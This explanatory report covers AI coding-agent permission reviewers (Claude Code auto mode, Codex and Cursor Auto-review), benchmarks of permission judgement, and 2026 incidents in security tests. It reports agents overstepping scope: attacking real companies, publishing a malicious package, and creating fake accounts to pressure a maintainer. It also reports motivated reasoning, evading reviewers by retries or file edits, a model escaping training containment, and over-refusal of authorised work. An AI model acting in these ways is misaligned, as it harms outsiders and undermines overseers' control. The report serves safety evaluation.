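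A person might make the same mistake, but it is a particular problem for a classifier, which has to accept real permission so that users can get dangerous but necessary work done. Yet almost any action an overeager agent takes will have some connection to what the user wrote. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. According to the current documentation, users must name the specific action, but Anthropic's August article on auto mode doesn't give a new miss rate for the 52 cases.

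### A test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode in April on requests that left unclear what the agent was allowed to do. They wrote 128 prompts asking an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some prompts named the exact target, while others only hinted that something needed attention. Each simulated environment contained near matches that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as another person's similarly named files. An answer key listed the permitted targets.

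The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected a target outside the answer key, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 20% of the permitted actions. Another language model judged which actions were permitted, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

Of the misses, 44% never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected to use, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects instead. Auto mode treats edits inside the project as safe, so 93 of the 253 actions skipped the classifier, including 51 that should have been blocked. The agent made these edits because they were the next method it found while exploring, not to avoid review.

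The simulation probably exaggerates how often this happens. Most companies don't keep their data in a project file that an agent can edit. But some control servers and other systems through project files, and an edit to one of these files can have real consequences as soon as another program acts on it. The list of protected files in the November documentation doesn't cover such files in general.

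The classifier also made many mistakes on the actions it did review. It allowed 70% of those outside the answer key and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. It was stricter in environments that looked like production systems, but it also blocked far more permitted actions there. Ji and colleagues suspect that it was responding to signs of risk, such as a command that affects many things at once, instead of checking whether the user had authorised each target. With auto mode, the agent completed 42 of 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 when it ran without checks.

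Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%. Their test deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas the 17% comes from ordinary work in which an agent sometimes does more than it was allowed to.

### Could any reviewer have known?

A later test on the same prompts suggests that many of these mistakes were hard to avoid. Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the prompts in November on three coding agents, including a newer version of Claude Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Its classifier missed 13 of the 24 actions outside the answer key (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). The 54% should be compared with the earlier 70%, not the 81%, because Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached the classifier. With so few actions, the difference could easily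 be due to chance.

The classifier's decisions also varied between runs. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second. At least six actions therefore got different decisions in the two runs, so an agent may sometimes get a blocked command approved by trying it again.

Across the three products, 143 actions fell outside the answer key. For 132 of them, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for certain tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't specified whose files it could delete. A careful person with only the classifier's information could not have known which deletions were permitted.

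Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the agent's limits, such as whose files it could delete. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the Claude Code agent repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, it proposed no actions outside them, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

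These are very large improvements for one sentence, but the researchers wrote the sentences knowing the correct answers. Real users may not think of every limit, particularly when an agent finds a way forward that they didn't expect. The classifier also needs to know what a command refers to. Yang and colleagues tested this on nine models with a common procedure. Even with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations when they couldn't read tool results, and 4% when they could. Hiding tool results to protect the classifier from planted instructions therefore makes it miss more forbidden actions, at least when commands identify their target only by a number.

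When a request is ambiguous, a strict classifier blocks permitted actions and a lenient one approves forbidden ones. Asking the user would often be better, but auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's prompt calls for them. Yang and colleagues recommend that systems ask for clarification when the limits are uncertain, but they didn't measure how many extra questions this would add.

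### Later hardening and evidence from real sessions

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, look for weaknesses in it. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked which ones the classifier missed. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks along with recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting.

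Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had already studied, so the second set is better evidence that the changes work on new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes also made the classifier block more harmless actions in this test.

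Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting records from a production database. The agent caused serious harm without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

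These percentages cover only the sessions that the safety systems flagged. If they had flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as sessions with manual approval, for example, serious harm would have been slightly more common per session in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so we can't tell from this comparison which mode is safer.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

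The published miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%, largely because the tests disagree about what the classifier should have blocked.

| Test | What the classifier should have blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, artificial leaks | Attempts to send private data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after hardening | Attacks designed to get past the classifier | 7% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | One clearly dangerous command per session | 11% |
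| Anthropic, staff sessions | Real actions that went too far | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | Actions on forbidden targets | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits not stated | The same actions | 67% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions on forbidden targets, including unreviewed edits | 81% |

The 67% differs from the 54% in Yang and colleagues' original run because it comes from a repeat run. They used the repeat to measure the effect of stating the limits.

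The classifier does better against deliberate attacks than against an agent that is only trying to help. Sending passwords to a stranger's website is wrong in nearly every project, so the classifier can recognise it without knowing much about the user. Cancelling a job is harder to judge, because the command can look the same whether it does what the user wanted or destroys a colleague's work.

The tests also count different kinds of mistakes. Ji and colleagues count a miss when the classifier lets an agent restart the wrong service in a test environment, although this may do no lasting damage. A reviewer meant only to prevent catastrophes could reasonably allow it. The tests with clearly dangerous actions are therefore better evidence of whether auto mode will prevent a disaster. Results for an agent given vague instructions on a shared system are likely to be closer to those in the last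 two rows.

### How auto mode became the default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Anthropic's Team plan, and all Claude Code users could choose it from 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). On 28 September, Anthropic extended this default to every plan and provider for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code (Anthropic, release notes, 2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week for the Pro, Max and Team plans.

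Auto mode is the default only where nobody has chosen another setting. Users can return to manual approval, and administrators can switch auto mode off for a whole organisation. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode, as do scripted runs with no chosen mode. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has already set up something to approve it.

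## Codex and Cursor: free action inside a sandbox, review at its edge

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges most of the shell commands an agent tries to run. In OpenAI's Codex, a model has far fewer commands to judge, because the agent works inside a sandbox and needs approval only to go outside it. Since April 2026, users have been able to let a second model give or refuse that approval, an option OpenAI calls Auto-review. Cursor, the code editor whose agent deleted the PocketOS database, introduced a feature with the same name in May.

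### From 10,000 actions to three questions

By default, Codex can read files, edit those in the project folder and run commands there, but it can't use the network. It therefore has to ask for approval before downloading a software package, for example. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* explains that turning on the feature changes only who reviews these requests. It doesn't give the agent network access or let it write to more folders.

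Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts instead of three questions. OpenAI says sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often overall, though the ratio depends on the work and how the user set up the sandbox.

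The sandbox also reduces the number of false alarms, because the reviewer checks fewer actions. A reviewer that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions would block about 100 if it checked all 10,000, but only about seven if it checked 720. With fewer actions to check, OpenAI can use a slower reviewer. At launch it used GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason briefly, and found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and what the user wanted.

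### What the reviewer reads, and what a denial does

OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions because the main one is trained to finish the task and may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a particular action should run. It should reject actions that send secrets to untrusted destinations, search for credentials or destroy data irreversibly, but it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

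OpenAI's reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic keeps the agent's messages and tool results away from its classifier, which did worse when it could read them. OpenAI's reviewer has more facts, such as which job a number refers to, but it can also read a mistaken claim by the agent or an instruction planted in a file. In OpenAI's attack tests, people and models misled it into approving commands.

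After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same outcome by another route. It may continue only in a materially safer way; otherwise it must stop and ask. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent could keep retrying a dangerous request by mixing in enough harmless ones to stay below both limits.

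Users can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer sees the user's approval and can still refuse if the policy bars users from permitting that kind of action.

### Catch rates on invented cases

Trębacz and colleagues published these results:

| Test | Caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations | 90.3% |
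| Planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload files | 99.3% |
| Planted instructions of all kinds, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test of monitoring systems | 96.1% |

The MonitoringBench figure is the share of runs in which the reviewer would have rejected at least one action, so it may include runs where the rejected action wasn't the harmful one. Most of the misses in the 90.2% result were actions the reviewer judged too minor to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

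The overeager actions and planted instructions were synthetic because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. The snapshot had seven denials in 10,000 actions. Even if all seven were dangerous, collecting 100 such cases would take about 143,000 actions, and they would include only the ones the reviewer had caught. Finding the ones it missed would mean searching through everything it approved. With synthetic cases, the researchers know the right answer from the start.

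However, researchers can only invent dangers they have thought of, and an exploring agent often gets into trouble in ways nobody expected. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of invented data leaks and 17% of real overeager actions. This gap is a reason not to assume that Auto-review catches 90% of overeager actions in real work, although it doesn't measure the effect of using invented cases, since the two figures cover different kinds of danger.

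OpenAI used real requests to measure false alarms. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI staff had approved by hand. The remaining 0.9% may include dangerous commands that staff had approved without reading.

### Cursor's version

Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes how Cursor handles each shell command, web request or call to an outside tool. Actions on the user's allowlist run immediately. Other actions run in the sandbox if they can, and the rest go to a classifier. If a command fails because of a sandbox restriction, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox, but the classifier reviews that attempt.

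The classifier can open files before it decides, so it can read a script before the agent runs it. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that they wanted a small, fast model because the agent has to wait for each decision. To their surprise, models that reasoned less weren't always faster. A model that had trouble interpreting the policy could take longer and still give a worse answer.

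To test the classifier, Cursor recorded about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, removed repeated actions and labelled the remaining 6,122. It added synthetic cases for the same reason as OpenAI. The developers ran each case several times. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually concluded that the policy or prompt was too vague and tightened it.

In use, Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Auto-review in Codex denied about 1% of requests in OpenAI's snapshot, but this doesn't show that Cursor is stricter, because the two products send different actions to review. Gomes and McPeak compare the 7% with the roughly 40% of actions previously blocked at some business customers, which is misleading because one figure counts chats and the other counts actions. More importantly,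 they don't report what share of the actions that should be blocked the classifier catches. Without that, a low interruption rate doesn't show that the classifier works, since one that approved everything would never interrupt anyone.

### What users have now

Auto-review has been Cursor's recommended default since 29 May 2026, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. A week earlier, Cursor had stopped offering new users the option to be asked every time, though they can get the same effect by leaving the list of allowed actions empty. By late November, Auto-review's classifier was running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with Anthropic's Haiku as the fallback.

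OpenAI has been more cautious with its customers than with its staff. By the end of April, its staff were already using Auto-review for most of their work in the Codex desktop app. OpenAI lists the user as the default reviewer in Codex. In September, its help page *权限* ("Permissions") still recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop app users had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it.

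The reviewer may also have changed since OpenAI tested it. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in April Codex stopped naming GPT-5.4 as the reviewer and began using the label "codex-auto-review", which would let OpenAI replace the model behind it. A version released on 18 November also changed how Codex selects its reviewer (Releasebot, *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). The catch rates from April therefore may not describe the current product.

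### Enforced limits or a model's judgement

Simon Willison would rather rely on the sandbox. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against planted instructions because it is "non-deterministic by nature", so the same input can get different answers. A sandbox that restricts files and network access applies the same rule every time.

Willison gave an example from that same day. Auto mode's default rules let an agent install the software packages a project lists as requirements, and attackers had just compromised one such package, LiteLLM. To block the installation, a reviewer would have to know that the package had become malicious. A sandbox that allows connections only to a few approved sites would keep the package from sending stolen passwords to the attacker's server, even if no one knew it was malicious.

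The companies reply that users switch strict sandboxes off, in Codex by choosing Full Access. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux gave some evidence for this in a statement that Willison quoted in July. OpenAI had looked into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, and found that this happened most often in Full Access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review running. The model would try to create a temporary home folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, and would delete the real one by mistake.

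The deletions support both sides. The default sandbox lets an agent write only to approved folders, so it should have prevented them, but it could not protect users who had turned it off.

Codex already has much of what Willison asks for. In the snapshot, enforced limits alone governed about 93% of actions, so the dispute is about the other 7%. Refusing them all would make the agent useless for many tasks, and sending them to the user would bring back the prompts that people approve without reading. For routine requests, a reviewing model that catches most of the dangerous ones is probably the best of these options. The model is a weaker defence where a single miss would be ruinous or an attacker can keep trying until something works. In those cases, an enforced limit is worth some inconvenience because the agent can't change it by arguing.

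Sandboxes can also be made less annoying. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve everything. For example, they can add a particular scratch folder, or allow one test command rather than every Python program. Each exception is a fixed rule that someone chose deliberately. Willison has since worked on "external sandboxes", described in a 2026 post, which confine the code an agent runs but leave the agent itself outside.

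Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee, and OpenAI writes that it doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide one. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that Cursor's documentation began in June to describe both the classifier and the lists of allowed actions as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries.

### What review at the edge cannot catch

The reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it misses harm done inside. An agent could delete a day's unsaved work in the project folder, or write a faulty script that the user later runs with full permissions. If a fifth of all dangerous actions happened inside the sandbox, a reviewer that caught 90% of the others would catch only 72% of the total. The one-fifth share is hypothetical, and OpenAI hasn't published a real figure.

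How much harm an agent can do inside the sandbox depends on where the sandbox's edge is. By default, Cursor's agent can read most files outside the project, and its sandboxed commands can reach a long list of websites that programmers need, including the code-sharing site GitHub. In principle, a command could read a private file and upload it to GitHub without any review. Since October, users have been able to require approval for reading files outside the project, but they have to turn this setting on.

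A sandbox around each agent doesn't stop agents from affecting one another, either. In a passage Willison quoted in October, the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that personal agents connected through email, Slack or shared documents have everything necessary for a worm to spread, even if each is deployed separately.

OpenAI also warns that Auto-review is no defence against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. The reviewer judges one request at a time, without seeing the agent's private reasoning, so it would be unlikely to detect either. OpenAI says that addressing this danger requires other methods, such as monitoring the agent's reasoning.

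### Risky but authorised, or simply unauthorised?

An honest agent still needs a reviewer that can distinguish a risky action the user has permitted from one the user hasn't. The same refund command may be permitted while an employee has authority to issue it and forbidden once that authority ends. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on 50 such scenarios, each with one action in four contexts. Two contexts permit the action and two forbid it, so a reviewer that always gives the same answer gets half the contexts wrong. Three security experts labelled all 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on 186.

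Two of the eight reviewers tested made no mistakes on the 160 scored cases. They were Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, and Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies written policies. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, was the worst at stopping forbidden actions. It approved 72 of the 80, presumably because actions such as unauthorised refunds contain nothing offensive.

A second set of 1,594 requests came from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that use fixed rules to determine who may do what. Their decisions served as the correct answers. The table shows results on the 1,215 requests used for scoring, including results for pairs of reviewers that both had to approve a request.

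| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 648 |

Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B prevented one wrong approval and caused 171 more refusals of permitted requests. This is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more harm than 171 wrong refusals. In ordinary work this tradeoff would probably be worse, because far fewer than 37% of requests are forbidden.

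Jing and colleagues also found that a broken reviewer can look strict. In one run, they asked Qwen3.5-9B to set out its findings and evidence in a fixed format. None of the 80 forbidden actions went through, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. For the other 58, it gave no readable decision, so the system blocked the action by default. Only 10 of the 80 permitted actions ran. When software forced the model to keep to the format, 71 permitted actions ran and no forbidden ones did, although up to six forbidden actions got through in repeat runs.

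The best results here are far better than those of Claude Code's classifier on ambiguous requests, probably because Jing and colleagues gave each reviewer the policy and the evidence for permission in writing. Claude Code's classifier also improved greatly when users stated their limits. Capable models seem able to apply written permissions, but much less able to guess unstated ones.

### When the agent itself has to judge permission

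*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests the acting model instead of a separate reviewer. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse in the other. They differ only in a fact that the surrounding software can verify, such as whether a memo really came from a colleague or whether the user has permission to read a client's files. The agent passes only if it gets both scenarios right.

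Ten leading models took the test in April and May 2026. The averages were:

| What the model had | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about permissions | 40% | 61% | 5.8% |
| Verified sources and a list of permissions | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same, plus software that blocks every unauthorised action | 100% | 63% | 63% |

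Without the extra information, the two halves look identical and a model can pass only by chance, so the 5.8% is not evidence of poor judgement. But Siu and colleagues examined four existing agent systems and found that none reliably gives the model the user's identity and permissions, so models in those systems have to make most permission decisions without this information.

Better information made the models refuse more unauthorised requests but hardly helped them complete authorised ones. In 22% of a sample of 500 failures to complete authorised requests, the model refused because the material was sensitive, without mentioning permission. For example, a model might decline to send a file because it was "HR data", even though the user was authorised to have it. Such a model is reacting to risk instead of checking authorisation, much as Ji and colleagues suspected of Claude Code's classifier.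 In the fully informed condition, 15% of the failures came from reaching the test's five-turn limit, which makes them less meaningful. Newer models may do better.

Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should check permissions, which supports Willison's preference for enforced limits. For two of the three scenario types, the software only has to look up the action in a list of what the user may do. In the third, it also has to trace which document prompted the agent to act, and that is much harder. A lookup works only if someone has recorded the permissions. A company may keep a list of who can open its payroll files, but a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" has usually not listed which ones it may delete.

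## Agents that entered real systems during security tests in 2026

An agent may recognise that an action is harmful and take it anyway. Evidence of this comes from security tests in 2026 in which agents attacked real people and companies. The testers had let the agents explore freely because the targets were supposed to be simulated, so mistakes would do no harm. Investigators could later read the agents' written reasoning and rerun parts of the tests with different information.

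### What the testers told the agents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. To measure the models' full ability, the testers switched off the filters that normally stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in seven runs, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The testers told the agents they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the agents connected. No prompt listed which systems the agents were allowed to attack.

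Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model checked whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it had reached a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it kept attacking. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task, so it lacked the simplest fallback action.

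Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers download from. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and all of them probably belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of the computers exposed its access credentials, and Mythos 5 used these to enter the firm's live database.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in late July with agents it had deliberately connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's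 maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI accepted some of the blame. Cyber Daily reports that a mistake in the set-up left the exercise with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more transgressive ideas. AISI also hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, because it thought their alignment training, which teaches them to act as intended, made this unnecessary. Jha and colleagues had seen similar behaviour on a smaller scale, when agents doing simple jobs found a file missing and began getting round access controls.

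### Evidence that Mythos 5 discounted

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the agents, in their reasoning, had regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to reasoning biased towards whatever justifies the agent's plan.

Anthropic showed the result of each action in the Mythos 5 run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% of the results as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

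The comparison is not entirely fair to Mythos 5. The testers had told it that it had no internet access, and the copies didn't have that information, so it had reason to be somewhat sceptical that the systems were real. But its view also changed during the run in a way the evidence doesn't explain. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. When it published the package more than 1,300 actions later, it almost never did.

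Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Only a blunt statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

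Reminders of the rules also wore off quickly. When Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns if the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A limit stated once at the start of a long session may therefore have little influence by the time the agent is looking for a way around an obstacle.

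In October, Anthropic called the conduct in AISI's test "a severe form of dishonesty". The fake accounts in that test were meant to deceive an outsider. In the September cases, Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence from the testers.

### The replay experiment

AISI replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, to test whether the model would have left the maintainer alone if it had known that the maintainer was real (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Another model simulated the replies to Mythos 5's commands, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach the internet.

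When the record of a session grows too long, the software normally replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. In Mythos 5's original summary, real people were misleadingly described as "personas". The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones, then prepared 16 clarifications that they could add to the summary in different combinations. These included statements that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, that an attack would have consequences for real people and that it would not help the agent reach the flag.

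For each model, the experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers put 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16 clarifications into the summary, selecting them at random.
2. They let the agent continue the task for up to 50 turns, 25 times at each of the nine levels, which made 225 runs.
3. A model classified each run according to whether the agent continued the attack. Preparing a further attack counted, even if the agent didn't complete it.
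4. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. More clarifications made these answers more frequent but did not lower the attack rate. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section stating that the maintainer was real and ordering the agent not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

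The explicit order reduced the rate from 100% to 12%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an order would usually come from the user or the system's instructions, not from a summary. The summary also still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, so Mythos 5 had conflicting information. This may explain some of the attacks, but an agent that has just read that its plan would harm a stranger without helping the task has good reason to stop and ask.

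Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Why the agent's own judgement was not enough

The rule for deciding when to ask a reviewer uses the agent's estimate of the chance of harm, p. So far, the main worry has been that an exploring agent's estimate will be inaccurate. In the replay, Mythos 5 could answer reasonably when asked about the danger and then act without regard to its answer. A more accurate estimate would not fix this, because the estimate has to affect what the agent does.

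The agent may not have considered possible harm while it was working. Depending on the model, its reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked. A model has to consider harm when asked about it directly, but during a difficult task its attention goes to the next obstacle. If so, making the agent assess each risky action before taking it might help. This would not be enough for every agent, because some considered the harm and attacked anyway.

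Järviniemi and colleagues favour a less innocent explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 bad arguments that the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 argued that a responsible exercise would never direct it at a stranger, so the maintainer must belong to the exercise. But the exercise had not directed it at the maintainer; the model had found the project by searching for it. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, and all the arguments supported continuing. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped the model finish tasks, but they don't know enough about the training to confirm this. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no single one.

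A simpler explanation, at least in part, may be momentum: the replay started in the middle of an attack, and Anthropic had found that reminders had much less effect after a few turns. This could also explain why a blunt statement about a live computer changed Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's reruns while AISI's many clarifications did not. The model read Anthropic's statement in the latest result, before it had committed to publishing the package, whereas AISI's clarifications were spread through a long summary of an attack already under way.

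Alternatively, Mythos 5 may have believed that it was being tested and that nobody could be hurt, which would have been correct in the replays because they were simulations. Its written reasoning gives this limited support. It considered whether the results of its commands were simulated in 9% of the replay runs. In 2% of runs in a separate set of simulated security tests, it wrote that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. But when researchers asked it afterwards what those tests were for, it answered that they were alignment tests 45% of the time, so it may have suspected more than it wrote.

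This reading would make the replay weaker evidence of indifference to real people, but the agent would still be unsafe to trust. In the original incident, the maintainer was real and Mythos 5 attacked anyway. An agent that treats its surroundings as simulated whenever that suits its task is dangerous even if it sincerely believes they are. A supervisor also can't rely on an agent's claim that it is in a simulation. OpenAI found that its models seemed to believe this in 0.76% of the traffic from its own staff's use, which was real work.

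It is better to ask a copy of the model that isn't doing the task whether the systems are real, and to have software enforce the answer. In Anthropic's test, fresh copies recognised much more readily that the systems were real. However, a second model can repeat the agent's mistake if it reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that monitors reading this reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it led them to conclude that everything was simulated. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions live, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

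### How newer models did

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, two to five times each, to find out how common such attacks are. Each exercise began after several failed attempts at the task. The researchers recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
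|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate is more reassuring when the agent stopped for the right reason. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same attitude might succeed. OpenAI's newer models attacked more often, but GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated.

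Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Anthropic credits changes in training for at least some of the improvement in their reasoning. AISI says it can't tell whether the models became better behaved or better at noticing tests. Opus 5.5, the only model in the main replay comparison that never continued the attack, also suspected tests more often.

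How often a model acts harmfully depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own version of an exercise that could be solved only by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly in roughly 30%. Opus 5 often continued the attack in AISI's replay, although it delivered malicious code in only 1% of the 100-exercise test. One likely reason is that the replay began with an attack already under way, and a model that seldom starts a harmful plan may still be bad at abandoning one.

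### Containing exploration and stopping it

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) writes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its security tests. This returns to the original idea of exploring safely in simulation, but with a boundary that doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

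Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped in September through a gap in its network restrictions. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that its most advanced models now train without live internet access, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also has its strongest models test the containment continually. This is a sensible use of exploration, because these agents find weaknesses before a model in training does. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (isolated computers simulated in software), reach the internet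 and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The discoveries let OpenAI strengthen its defences, but they also show that a capable agent can find weaknesses in a boundary that looks secure.

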